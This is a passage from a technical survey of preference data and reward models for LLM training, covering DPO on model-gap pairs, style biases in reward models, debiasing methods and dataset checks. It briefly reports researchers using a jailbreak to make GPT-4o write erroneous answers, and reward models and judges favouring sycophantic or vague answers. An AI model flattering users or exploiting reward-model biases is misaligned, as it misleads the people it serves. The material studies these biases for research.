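A small model can also be better than the assistant at some tasks even if its average score is lower. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on competition mathematics, twice the assistant's 31.2, so it isn't surprising that training on its answers raised the assistant's score to 42.6. The gain on GSM8K's school-level problems is harder to explain this way. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2, below the assistant's 76.0, but training the assistant to prefer the 1.5B model's answers over the 0.5B model's raised the assistant's score to 79.8.

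Two pairs show what the assistant could have learned. In one, a girl brings 30 cupcakes to a class with 24 pupils present, a teacher and an aide. The 3B model counts 26 people and correctly answers that four cupcakes are left. The 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers six. In the other pair, both models correctly answer "Yes" when asked whether a given answer is right, but only the larger one explains why. The source label marks the larger model's answer as better, although the prompt asked only for a yes or no.

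Geng and colleagues then checked how much the labels mattered. They trained an assistant on the 3B and 1.5B pairs with GPT-4o's labels instead of the size labels, and it scored 62.9. The switch changed about a fifth of the labels but made no clear difference to the score. Size labels may be as useful as GPT-4o's, or DPO may tolerate many wrong labels as long as most are right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

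Much of the small difference between the two assistants comes from AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length. The assistant trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured longer answers when it relabelled the pairs.

Geng and colleagues also tested reversed labels with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training it with DPO to prefer its own answers over those of Llama 3.2 3B raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The direction of the labels therefore appears to matter, but the two DPO results are only about a point apart. They didn't reverse the labels on the Qwen pairs, where the gain of six points would have made the effect easier to see.

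The main average also leaves out safety. Geng and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get an assistant to give harmful answers. Training on the 3B and 1.5B pairs lowered the assistant's score from 90.1 to 74.7, while training on Tülu 3's judged pairs lowered it to 79.1. They suspect the drop to 74.7 came from Qwen 2.5 3B's own weakness on these tests, where it scored 57.6 and the 1.5B model scored 71.1.

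The Llama pairs don't fit that explanation. Llama 3.2 3B was harder to jailbreak than the 1B model (80.5 against 74.4), but the score of the assistant trained on their pairs still fell to 82.0. All these datasets used the same prompts, and Geng and colleagues think the prompts may have caused much of the general decline in safety.

### How wide the quality gap needs to be

To study the gap, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o grade 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, then used the grades to calculate each dataset's average quality delta.

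The trained assistant generally improved as the delta increased to about 0.55, but larger deltas brought no further benefit. Tülu 3's judged pairs followed the same trend. Both those pairs and the 3B over 1.5B pairs had deltas above 0.55, which helps explain why they worked equally well.

The trend doesn't show why wide gaps help. A wider gap usually means fewer wrong labels, but it also gives the assistant larger differences to learn from. The same seven models wrote the answers in all 21 datasets, so one model's peculiarities could affect several results.

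The quality of the chosen answers mattered less once they were about as good as the assistant's own. With SFT, the assistant improved only when it imitated stronger models, and the stronger the model, the more it improved. With DPO, the best dataset with chosen answers from the 3B model helped more than SFT on the 72B model's answers. Pairs in which the 1.5B model wrote the chosen answers helped less than expected from their delta, probably because that model was much weaker than the assistant.

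Training on two datasets made the assistant worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model. The rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. GPT-4o had graded the 72B model higher on average than either smaller model, so labels that are right on average can still produce a worse assistant.

During training on these two datasets, the assistant became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the assistant's own, because the assistant then becomes less likely to produce good answers.

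### Why the results conflict

The experiments that helped and those that did harm differ in several ways:

| Trained assistant | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Passes | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | The assistant itself | 18 | 5.0 points lower at best |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | The assistant itself | Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.4 points higher |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6.2 points higher |
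| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 32B or 14B | 1 | Lower |

The scores come from different benchmarks, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. The choice of benchmark probably doesn't explain the drop in the first row, though, because that assistant also lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results largely rule out repeated passes over the same data as the cause of the drop in score. They saved the assistant after each of 18 passes, and the best version was 5.0 points below the starting score, so the score had fallen by at least that much after the first pass. One pass consisted of about 2,000 updates, fewer than the roughly 3,100 in a single pass over one of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets.

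Other training settings could still explain the different outcomes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a learning rate two to four times as high as the ones Geng and colleagues tried on those datasets. Geng and colleagues also divided each answer's change in log-probability by its length, which reduces the influence of long answers. Neither group tested these explanations.

The revision pairs also used the assistant's own answers as the rejected ones, and they raised the best score on both sets of questions, so this alone isn't enough to cause harm. It could still be harmful when the chosen answers come from a very different model, because DPO would then train the assistant away from whatever is typical of it, including what it does well. A developer could test this by keeping GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the chosen ones and replacing the rejected answers with ones from a smaller Llama model,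 but neither group did.

The starting checkpoint seems to affect how much an assistant can gain. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already had preference training, while Tülu 3 8B SFT had not. When Geng and colleagues trained finished Llama assistants, scores rose by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. But a finished assistant can still improve. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, the judged pairs improved the same Llama checkpoint that the Stronger Preferred pairs made worse.

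Training on chosen answers from a much stronger model doesn't always harm the assistant. Xu and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4's answers. As a rough guide to the gap between such models, GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 3 8B Instruct by 17 points on MixEval-Hard. Geng and colleagues used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones in six datasets, and four of those datasets improved the assistant.

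Geng and colleagues' explanation, that both answers were too good, is also incomplete. In six of their datasets, even the rejected answers came from a model stronger than the assistant, but only two of the six lowered the assistant's score. The explanation doesn't fit the Stronger Preferred pairs at all, because their rejected answers were exactly at the assistant's level.

None of these studies compared pairs from one model family with pairs from two while keeping the quality gap and the assistant fixed, so the effect of model family is unknown. Two Qwen models probably have more in common than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama do, so their answers may differ less in ways irrelevant to quality. Xu and colleagues also took both answers from one developer's models. But the harmful pairings of large Qwen models came from a single family too, so a shared family doesn't guarantee a good result.

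D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' explanation, that the paired answers differ in ways unrelated to quality, has had the most direct test. The same strong model produced both the revised answers and the ones written from scratch, and the prompts, rejected answers, starting checkpoint and number of passes were the same. Only the revisions helped. This is good but not conclusive evidence that writing an answer from scratch introduces changes that can hurt the assistant. A revised answer is also closer to what the assistant would have written anyway, and that alone might make training safer.

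That explanation fits the harmful Qwen pairings less well, because models from one family should have fewer unrelated differences. The two failures may have separate causes.

### Olmo 3 and the models that followed

Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers. Few openly available models did this when its developers were collecting data, so they could not easily gather varied answers for a judge to compare. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports that more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B made the model worse. The developers therefore used Qwen 3 32B's answers as the chosen ones and paired them with rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B.

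They removed chosen answers that were on irrelevant topics or mentioned other models' identities. They left the rejected answers unfiltered because a wrong answer might be a useful contrast. They then trained for one pass, trying several dataset sizes because they had found stopping early was important.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 Think 7B, before and after DPO | Olmo 3 Think 32B, before and after DPO |
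|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 57.6, 62.7 | 66.2, 70.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8, 75.1 | 75.8, 81.9 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 57.9, 60.6 | 70.5, 74.5 |
| Answers compared by a judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.9, 50.6 | 69.1, 78.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 77.9, 75.9 | 83.9, 80.6 |
| Following unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 30.0, 28.3 | 37.0, 34.4 |

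The larger model improved on 14 of 17 benchmarks and the smaller one on 11. Both got worse at following precise instructions, but later reinforcement learning more than made up for this. Reinforcement learning also helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

These results help reconcile the earlier studies. Qwen 3 32B was much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on most of these benchmarks, but its answers improved the Olmo model when paired with rejected answers from a far weaker model. Imitating the chosen answers alone had made the Olmo model worse, so the contrast with the weak answers must have contributed to the improvement. The developers report no version of these reasoning pairs with random or judged labels, so it isn't clear how much the accuracy of the source labels mattered.

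Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, was trained only partly on pairs in which the stronger model's answer was automatically labelled as the better one. Its developers had more models to choose from, so they added pairs labelled by an LLM judge. They report that the two kinds of pair improved results in complementary ways. They also controlled for length in the preference data.

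*Olmo 3* describes SmolLM3, which used the same pair of Qwen models, as an exception among recent reasoning models, most of which skipped preference training. SmolLM3's developers didn't follow preference training with reinforcement learning.

The Olmo pairs were still in use in September 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on the 7-billion-parameter version of the dataset.

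At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it was after SFT, which did not happen when the developers used the same recipe on an ordinary model. They suspected that the load-balancing settings were unsuitable for DPO's learning rate, which is much lower than that of earlier training. After they turned load balancing off, DPO improved the quality of the answers without harming the model's reasoning. Both attempts used the same pairs and labels, so a poor result with DPO does not necessarily mean that the labels are bad.

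## Experiments that separate quality from style

A stronger model's answers usually differ from a weaker model's in both content and style, so training on them can't show which difference mattered. Arena's style adjustment has a similar problem, because it estimates the effect of style from votes on answers that also differ in content. Researchers can separate content from style by rewriting an answer in another style while keeping its content, or by introducing an error while keeping its style. Then they check whether a reward model's scores or an assistant's behaviour change.

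### One extra heading

Geng and colleagues ran such an experiment alongside their work on pairs from small models. They used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections with bold headings and the rejected answer had two. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 such sections per answer, more than either answer in a training pair.

| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections the model wrote afterwards |
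|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |

After training on preference pairs whose answers had at most three bold sections, the model wrote 81.1 sections per answer, making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference labels almost eliminated bold sections, and training on pairs with equal numbers of sections left the count nearly unchanged, so the difference in section count within each pair must have caused the increase. Supervised fine-tuning on the same three-section answers lowered the count to 4.4.

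DPO can overshoot like this because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. In every pair, the preferred answer had more headings, so the training data contained no example of an answer with too many.

Geng and colleagues treat the result as support for their theory, since they defined quality in this experiment as the number of bold sections. But the result also points to a risk with source labels, because if a stronger model regularly uses one more heading than a weaker one, DPO can learn that habit as easily as any difference in correctness.

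Style is also easier to change than ability. When the same researchers trained on pairs that ranked a larger Llama model's answer above a smaller one's, the benchmark average rose by only 0.4 points. Real pairs from a stronger and a weaker model differ in many ways at once, though, so training on them would probably strengthen any single habit less than it did here.

### Correct and wrong answers in three styles

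*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models by varying correctness and style separately. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. For each chat prompt, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers then used a jailbreak to make it write a version with factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each prompt and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

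The errors can be as small as one word. One correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer, which added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as detailed plain text and then as a short summary. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one make nine comparisons:

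| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of three of the nine cells. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three. One that scored answers only by style would get 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

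Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons, it chose the correct answer 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code, both worse than random guessing.

A rough calculation separates the influence of correctness from that of style. Suppose correctness adds $c$ to the log odds that the correct answer scores higher, and a more elaborate style adds $s$ to the log odds of whichever answer has it. The log odds are then $c + s$ on easy comparisons, $c$ on normal ones and $c - s$ on hard ones. Writing $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the easy accuracy $E$ and hard accuracy $H$ give

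$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{logit}(E) + \operatorname{logit}(H)\big), \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{logit}(E) - \operatorname{logit}(H)\big)$$

The table applies this to two reward models from the original study and three from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a later series.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, $c$ | Style, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
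| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.67 | 0.81 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.19 | 0.52 |

The calculation treats all comparisons alike even though they differ, but it predicts each model's normal accuracy to within four percentage points. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in the original study, a more elaborate style counted slightly more than correctness.

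SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy among the 20 best reward models in the original study because it leaned towards plainer answers. It scored below most of them on normal comparisons, where style doesn't help. Hard accuracy can therefore rise because a reward model has acquired a bias towards plainer answers.

The reward model in the last row has the highest RM-Bench scores of any discussed here. Its style weight is about half that of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and its correctness weight is more than three times as large, so most of its improvement on hard comparisons comes from recognising correct answers better. It also scored 97.8% on RewardBench, so its ordinary accuracy didn't suffer.

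People verified some of the preference labels in the training data, and a reward model trained on the verified pairs then helped to filter millions of others. In an ablation in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtering a sample of unchecked pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. With an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement over the initial reward model.

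These high scores don't rule out every bias, because RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Fein and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama version without the extra pairs and found that its scores still correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models. RM-Bench also takes its prompts from public datasets, so any overlap with the training data could inflate the scores.

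### Why one model writes both answers

Liu and colleagues object that if a benchmark compares answers from a stronger and a weaker model, a reward model can pass it by recognising the stronger model's style. They add that such benchmarks poorly test whether a reward model notices small errors, since two different models rarely write answers that differ in only one word.

The reward that best fits source labels, $\log p_s - \log p_w$, depends on how the two models' habits differ. If one model wrote both answers in the same style, its habits shift both rewards by about the same amount, so most of the remaining difference comes from the content.

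The invented reward model from earlier, which gives 0.98 points for correctness and 3.04 for formatting, matched held-out source labels as well as any reward could. If a test compared formatted and plain versions of each correct answer with formatted and plain versions of each wrong one, this reward model would get every easy and normal comparison right and every hard one wrong.

Generating both answers with the same model doesn't remove every clue to which one is correct. In the chat section of RM-Bench, the wrong answers with Markdown average 489 tokens and the correct ones 423, so a preference for length lowers accuracy even when both answers are in the same style category. GPT-4o did not reliably produce unsafe answers to harmful requests, so the researchers used a Llama model without safety restrictions for those. In these 284 cases, authorship is again a clue. The best reward model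 in the original study did far better on safety (95.7%) than on mathematics (60.6%) or code (54.5%), but authorship may not explain the gap, because a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer whichever model wrote it.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict how useful a reward model is for training. They compared four reward models with the assistants trained using them through reinforcement learning. The correlation between benchmark scores and the assistants' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07), compared with the 0.21 reported for RewardBench (p = 0.51). This favours RM-Bench, but four reward models are too few to settle the question.

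### Features that reward models value more than people do

RM-Bench shows that reward models respond to style, but it doesn't show whether people respond as strongly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the same pairs of answers, looking at length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, so neither had the advantage of being the untouched original. In an example about exercise, the jargon version uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" where the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure.

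Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature, then measured how often four reward models and three LLM judges disagreed with the human majority. Across all five features, the models disagreed 39.4% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The results differed greatly by feature:

- Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs, favouring the vague or technical version much more often than people did.
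- On list structure, they disagreed with people only about 15% of the time. The reward models nearly always preferred the list, but so did people.
- On sycophancy, reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did overall, but disagreed with them on about 40% of individual pairs. LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The sycophancy result is another case where similar averages hide disagreement on individual pairs. It also shows that developers can't assume an LLM judge and a reward model have the same biases.

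All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of these pairs, when only one answer contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Even this small lean towards jargon may have been enough to make the models favour it, because training can exaggerate a consistent difference. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

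The rewritten answers are more extreme than most real ones, and 100 pairs per feature give only rough estimates. Even so, the large differences for vagueness and jargon are probably not due to chance.

### Changing the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct these biases with counterfactual training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs taught the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer over the altered rejected one. ALMoST's length filter did the opposite by leaving more pairs in which the chosen answer was longer.

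Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not chosen structured or flattering answers more often than people did.

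The method makes overcorrection likely. In every new pair, the feature appears only in the rejected answer, so a reward model can lower its loss by penalising the feature everywhere. Adding some pairs in which a good answer has the feature and a bad one lacks it would make this shortcut less effective, so training would favour scoring answers on content instead.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept the original pairs but changed the weight of each. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's loss on each part of RM-Bench, then calculated weights that should raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without these weights. The last two columns show the earlier rough calculation applied to their results.

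| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 | $c$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| New weights, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| New weights, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Setting one target for each of the three difficulty levels reduced the influence of style by about two thirds and that of correctness by about a fifth. It also lowered ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.4 points. Setting separate targets for each subject preserved accuracy on normal comparisons but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points.

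The researchers used RM-Bench to calculate the weights, so it is not an independent test here. Scores on RewardBench 2, which is independent, fell both times. The weights can still help find problems in the data. Wang and colleagues found that a small class of training pairs caused performance to collapse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and an experiment without those pairs confirmed the cause.

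Lower easy accuracy isn't necessarily worse, because a reward model that picks the correct answer only for its length isn't measuring quality. But if better answers are more detailed in the data a developer cares about, a reward model that ignores detail will make some extra mistakes.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found the same trade-off in earlier corrections, which raised accuracy on hard comparisons but lowered it on easy ones. Its own method changes the activity of particular neurons in a trained reward model while the model scores an answer. This kept overall accuracy on RewardBench steady and avoided the loss on easy comparisons, although one reward model did slightly worse on hard ones.

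### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

A good answer should contain information about its prompt, while padding and flattery could appear in an answer to almost anything. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a training signal in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer. The lower the decoder's error, the more closely the answer is tied to its prompt.

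The decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. Since the answers to one prompt share a subject but vary in style, the decoder should rely on the subject.

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each chosen answer to make it longer or more flattering. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time, or 79.3% when trained on only one answer per prompt. But when it compared chosen answers with rejected ones, it was right 48.7% of the time.

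The decoder can therefore detect some empty additions but can't tell which of two ordinary answers is better. A wrong solution to an algebra problem is as closely tied to the problem as a correct one. Lu and colleagues accordingly use the signal to supplement preference labels. Writing $e(x, y)$ for the reconstruction error, their reward model minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) + k\,[e(x, y_c) - e(x, y_r)]\big)$$

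where $k$ sets the strength of the signal. In the ideal case, the result is the usual reward minus $k$ times the reconstruction error, so the reward model marks down answers that could belong to many prompts.

| RewardBench section | 2B reward model, without and with the signal | 9B reward model, without and with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8%, 96.9% | 96.4%, 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 54.8%, 59.0% | 63.4%, 68.9% |
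| Safety | 83.2%, 79.1% | 89.7%, 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 66.2%, 71.6% | 82.9%, 89.9% |
| All pairs | 72.5%, 74.5% | 83.2%, 86.8% |

Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on ordinary chat and safety fell. The larger model's loss on chat was about six of 358 pairs and may be due to chance. The clear explanation for the safety loss is that a refusal shares little with the harmful request it answers. The researchers turned the signal off for the most extreme pairs, which reduced the safety loss but did not eliminate it. They report results for the value of $k$ that worked best, which may somewhat overstate the overall gain.

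A separate test compared longer and shorter versions of the same helpful answers. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the longer version higher about three-quarters of the time. With the signal, it did so about half the time, as it should if the content is the same. In best-of-N sampling with eight candidates, the signal raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 only from 48.3% to 49.9% and didn't change the unadjusted rate.

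### Training a judge to name the relevant differences

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained an LLM judge to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. Factual errors, faulty reasoning and failures to follow instructions are material. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both answers against them and chooses one.

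A larger Qwen model went through the same steps to create examples for the judge to imitate. It wrote the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the full answers. This made it harder for the model to invent criteria that justified an answer it already preferred. The researchers kept an example only if the final verdict matched the dataset's label.

Reinforcement learning improved the judge further. One version rewarded the judge for every correct verdict. The full method rewarded a correct verdict only to the extent that the judge's stated differences and criteria matched those in the reference explanation.

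| Training of the 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Training on verdicts alone raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, and it nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts given for other reasons. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have missed this. The result suggests that source labels can teach a judge to rely on the wrong features even when they pick the right answer.

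Ordinary accuracy also rose with the full method. But a language model wrote the reference explanations, so "matching reasons" means agreement with that model's account of the difference, which may not reflect what people cared about.

Chen and colleagues claim to surpass all open-source reward models, but they omit the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose best 8-billion-parameter model scores about 20 points higher on RM-Bench and 12 points higher on RewardBench. Their comparison of training methods is more useful.

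### When style is part of quality

Style often makes an answer more useful, although all these corrections treat it as a distraction. Numbered steps are easier to follow while installing software, and a table can make a comparison of five phones readable. A reward model that ignores this kind of formatting will sometimes pick the less useful answer.

The human judgments in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study support this objection for list structure. People preferred the structured version about as often as reward models did, and counterfactual training made the reward models agree with people less. The judgments don't support the objection for jargon or vagueness, so a single penalty for "style" would treat very different features alike.

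A milder version of the objection applies to RM-Bench. In its chat section, short answers average 40 tokens, while detailed ones with Markdown average more than 400. A hard comparison can therefore pair a correct one-sentence summary with a full explanation that contains an error. Someone who needs the explanation might reasonably prefer it despite a minor error, so 100% hard accuracy isn't obviously the right target for every use.

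The best style depends on the request. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. For answers about armed robbery, the model wrote one prompt requesting a precise legal definition and another requesting an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

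A reward model with a fixed style preference would rank the four answers in the same order for every prompt. It would pick the right answer for a quarter of the prompts and get half of all pairs right. The best of 24 reward models and judges picked the right answer 49.27% of the time and got 69.97% of pairs right. Current reward models therefore adapt to the request somewhat, but not reliably.

Resisting style and judging whether it fits a request also appear to be different skills. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5%, while the Qwen version of the same size scored 70.1%. On Zhou and Li's pairs, the Qwen version scored slightly higher, at 70.0% against 68.0%. But language models wrote the prompts for these pairs and did most of the checking, so the scores on them measure whether a style fits the stated request, not whether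 it helped a reader.

To tell whether formatting helps readers or only appeals to them, researchers would need to measure more than preference. They could randomly assign readers a structured or plain version of the same content, then record how quickly readers find a fact, how many steps they complete correctly, or what they remember the next day. They should also include some answers with errors and record which answers readers accept. Suppose that readers of the plain version accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If structure changes those figures to 85% and 30%, it is helping people judge the content. If it changes them to 90% and 50%, it is making both correct and wrong answers more persuasive.

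The benefit of structure may also depend on the task. If lists help with instructions and comparisons but not with personal advice, a reward model should learn when to favour them rather than apply a fixed bonus or penalty. None of the experiments above measured what readers could do with an answer, so we can't tell from them how much of people's preference for structure reflects a real benefit.

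## How to test a set of pairs before relying on it

A developer can learn a lot about a set of model-gap pairs before training on all of it. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. It helps to decide before each test what result would count against the source labels.

### Reading a random sample

The developer draws pairs at random and has people judge them without knowing which model wrote which answer. The answers should appear in random order, and the judges should be able to call a tie. When a prompt has a checkable answer, a program can judge the pair instead.

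The number of pairs to read depends on the expected label agreement, $p$, and the acceptable margin of error, $e$. For a 95% confidence interval,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.04$, this gives about 384 pairs. A margin of two points requires four times as many. If agreement is only 60%, a four-point margin requires 576 pairs. A sample of 384 pairs is about as informative for a dataset of a million pairs as for one of 20,000. At 1.30 dollars per verdict, having three readers judge each of the 384 pairs costs about 1,500 dollars.

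Readers make mistakes, so even perfect labels wouldn't match every verdict. Having two people read the same pairs separately lets us estimate how often they err. If they agree on 80% of pairs and their mistakes are random, each is right about 88.7% of the time. If the labels match one reader on 76% of pairs, the share of correct labels, $t$, satisfies $0.887t + 0.113(1-t) = 0.76$, so $t$ is about 84%.

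Label agreement near 50% means the labels are useless. Labels that agree no more often than a trivial rule, such as always picking the longer answer, are almost as bad. A developer can compute the rule's agreement on the same sample without collecting more judgments.

This correction doesn't remove a bias that all the readers share. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that assertive wording affected how people marked errors, and that people preferred more assertive answers. If the stronger model sounds more certain, readers may confirm its labels for that reason alone.

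An LLM judge is cheaper than human raters but may share the bias being tested. According to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), judges favour text they find predictable, whether or not they wrote it. A judge that finds the stronger model's writing more predictable would therefore agree too often with labels that mark the stronger model's answer as the better one.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *JudgeBench* that automatic checks marked some correct answers as wrong because of small formatting errors. They had a second model check the answers and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. Weaker models probably make more formatting errors, so without this precaution source labels would look more accurate than they are.

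### Guessing the author from style

The next test checks whether style alone predicts which answer the stronger model wrote. The developer trains a classifier on some of the pairs, using only style features such as the differences in length, headings, lists and bold text between the two answers, and tests it on pairs with other prompts. Accuracy near 50% means these features are of little help in identifying the stronger model's answer. Accuracy of 80% or 90% means a reward model could match most of the labels without using the content, which is a reason not to rely on the pairs.

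Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) show in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that a classifier can often tell which model wrote an answer from its formatting alone. They took answers from four models of similar size, replaced all the text with a placeholder and kept only the Markdown. The classifier identified the right model 77.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the full text, it reached 96.3%.

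Models from one family were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy with the full text ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. When one model wrote both answers with different sampling settings, accuracy was between 50% and 60%.

A classifier can score almost as well as a trained judge without seeing the texts it compares. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation*, studied 1,625 pairs of texts describing the emotions in a video clip. Each pair came from two of seven models, and a person picked the more accurate description. A classifier given only each description's length and the model that wrote it scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the descriptions, video frames and sound scored 66.8.

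Length alone scored 56.1 and authorship alone 65.5. When the researchers shuffled the authors' names, the authorship score fell to 47.3, so the classifier's success depended on the real names. The trained judges never saw the names but could have inferred them from the wording, since a simple word-based classifier could identify the author 99.5% of the time.

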